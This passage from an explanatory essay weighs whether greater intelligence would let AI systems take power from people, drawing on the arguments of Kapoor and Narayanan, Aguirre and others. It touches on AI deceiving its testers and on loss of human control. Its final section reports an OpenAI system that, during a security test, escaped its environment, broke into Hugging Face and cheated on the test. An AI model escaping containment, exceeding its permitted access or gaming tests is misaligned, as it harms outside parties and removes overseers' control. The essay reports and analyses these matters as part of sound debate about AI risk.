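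Limits on prediction apply to both sides, but one side can still have an advantage. A general who can't foresee next year may still win by noticing each change an hour before the enemy does. A reader of the essay objected that an AI system would need to find only one plan for gaining a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to argue that no such plan exists. Another reader doubted their division of jobs into short-term and long-term ones, because mathematicians and engineers also work on plans that take years to produce results. If that is right, the high scores in some technical professions are poor evidence that long-range work needs less intelligence.

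Barak and Edelman expected long-range planning to be hard for machines to learn as well. If a system gets a reward only at the end, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, it will complete 37% of tasks with 100 steps but only about one in 23,000 of those with 1,000 steps. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had built a computer operating system for about $900. This doesn't refute the essay, because Barak and Edelman count software as short-term work if someone can test the result, whereas nobody can test a ten-year strategy before trying it.

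### Capability and power

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that intelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. They distinguish capability, or what a system can do, from power, or the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people would lose control only if capable systems also gained a great deal of power, and that society can prevent this.

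In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. They expect human limits to matter as much as they do in chess in few real-world tasks. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

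Organisations would also have to give the machines power. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get to run a factory. Human careers work in much the same way, but they weaken the argument by showing that success in a minor job doesn't guarantee good conduct in a major one. Good salespeople can turn out to be poor managers, and an official who plans to betray a ruler has good reason to be reliable until then. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI systems can deceive their testers but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

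Their definition of power also differs from power over other people. Humanity as a whole has become more powerful as its knowledge has grown, but among individuals in one society, capability and power are only loosely related. Hinton is worried about something more like the relationship between species, while LeCun's examples are all of relationships among humans.

Other people can also frustrate a clever planner. Adam Elkus's 2023 New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* gives the example of Vladimir Putin's plan to invade Ukraine. Putin prepared it almost alone, and everyone from informants to senior officers told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus concludes that a machine planner would have the same trouble with people. That seems right for a machine that depends on people for information and labour. But Putin was the superior, and his subordinates misled him. If people come to depend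 on AI systems for most of what they know, those systems will be able to mislead them in the same way.

### How far the human scores reach

Based on the figures from the Essex experiment, a team whose manager is one SD more intelligent beats an otherwise equal team about 53% of the time. If the benefit kept growing linearly, a manager ten SDs more intelligent than a rival would win 78% of the time. But an IQ of 250, which is ten SDs above average, has no meaning on any test, and nobody knows whether the benefit would keep growing at the same rate. The experiment's results would fit equally well if the benefit levelled off at an IQ of 150 or grew faster at higher IQs.

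Restriction of range makes it even harder to draw conclusions about machines from the human case. People may be so similar in intelligence, compared with the full range of possible minds, that other traits decide who leads. Intelligence could then be only weakly related to power among people and still be decisive between people and much more capable machines. But we would also see a weak relationship among people if intelligence had little to do with power, so the human case doesn't show that intelligence would be decisive.

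Children are the nearest human case to a very large gap in intelligence. AI Impacts quotes an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2023 compared people training very capable AI systems to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. The child owns the company but can hardly tell a good manager from a thief. Real heirs of that age usually keep their fortunes because trustees and judges, who are about as able as any manager, look after their interests. Less able superiors can therefore depend on the intelligence of other people. Those who think humans can stay in control expect AI systems to help people in a similar way, which would work only if those systems were trustworthy.

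### Conditions that people share

Most of the explanations for why less intelligent people control more intelligent ones assume that both are human. The table lists what each explanation depends on and how machines might differ.

| What keeps less intelligent people in charge | Why it works among people | How machines might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Rare combinations of traits | Few people have intelligence, energy and charm together | Developers could aim for the whole combination and copy it |
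| Reluctance to lead | Office costs able people income, time and privacy | A machine has no career to give up; its aims depend on its training |
| Preference for loyal subordinates | Selectors can turn down an able candidate they distrust | Unchanged while people choose, unless rivals gain too much by using the abler system |
| Coalitions | One person is no match for everyone else together | Many copies of a system could act together |
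| Pay and dismissal | Experts need an income, and others can replace them | A machine needs no salary, but it needs electricity and computers that people own |
| Legitimacy and property | Officials, banks and courts recognise the superior's rights | Unchanged while people do this work |
| Short lives | An ambitious subordinate has a few decades to build a following | Software doesn't age, though newer versions replace it |

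Some of these conditions could last a long time. A court can refuse to recognise a machine's claim to a factory however intelligent the machine is, and a mayor's signature would still be binding. But the mayor's authority depends on what the people who carry out orders expect of one another. If machines carried out most orders, the opinions of the remaining people might count for less. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher quoted by AI Impacts, wrote in 2014 that people would find it harder and harder to control events directly once machines did nearly all productive work, including management.

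Human bosses and their staff also experience time at the same speed. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her company. If she held a meeting every week by her own sense of time, her staff would see her about once a year. In the earlier example of formal and real authority, the subordinate's choice prevailed nearly twice as often as his superior's. If the superior had a fiftieth of the time, and this cut her chance of learning what the projects were worth from 0.3 to 0.006, his choice would prevail more than 130 times as often as hers.

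A person in charge might not mind losing control to a subordinate who wanted what she wanted. Aguirre argues that control would be impossible or meaningless even with a perfectly loyal machine. That is true if control means checking and directing the work. An owner who hires an excellent manager and stops coming to the office also gives up most of that control, and she may be quite happy with the result. The important difference is that she can still dismiss him if she changes her mind. The human evidence can't show whether people could still do that with a machine much faster and more capable than they are.

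### The argument in 2026

Neither side has changed its position. In June 2026 Hinton said that people are creating new beings that will soon be much smarter than their makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that nobody can treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects.

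Kapoor and Narayanan have acknowledged the growth in what AI systems can do without changing their view of who will hold power. In May 2026, they and three colleagues criticised Google's account of its operating system, pointing out that the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines. They still accepted it as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help. In another post that month, they argued that governments should prepare society to withstand the misuse of AI rather than try to keep powerful systems out of people's hands.

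That July, during a security test, an AI system from OpenAI got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in can be read either way. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, saw it as proof that AI systems have no goals of their own. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the system to look for complex ways to attack. Kaplan wrote that the system cheated on the test and then reported its results instead of using its freedom.

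The same facts also fit the worry that a machine could do harm without wanting to dominate anyone. OpenAI had asked the system to carry out attacks, but presumably not on another company. By Kaplan's own account, it broke into Hugging Face because it reasoned that the company's collection of security programs might help with the task. Kaplan is confident that even a superintelligent system would just sit and wait for instructions, but this system broke in to carry out instructions it had already been given.
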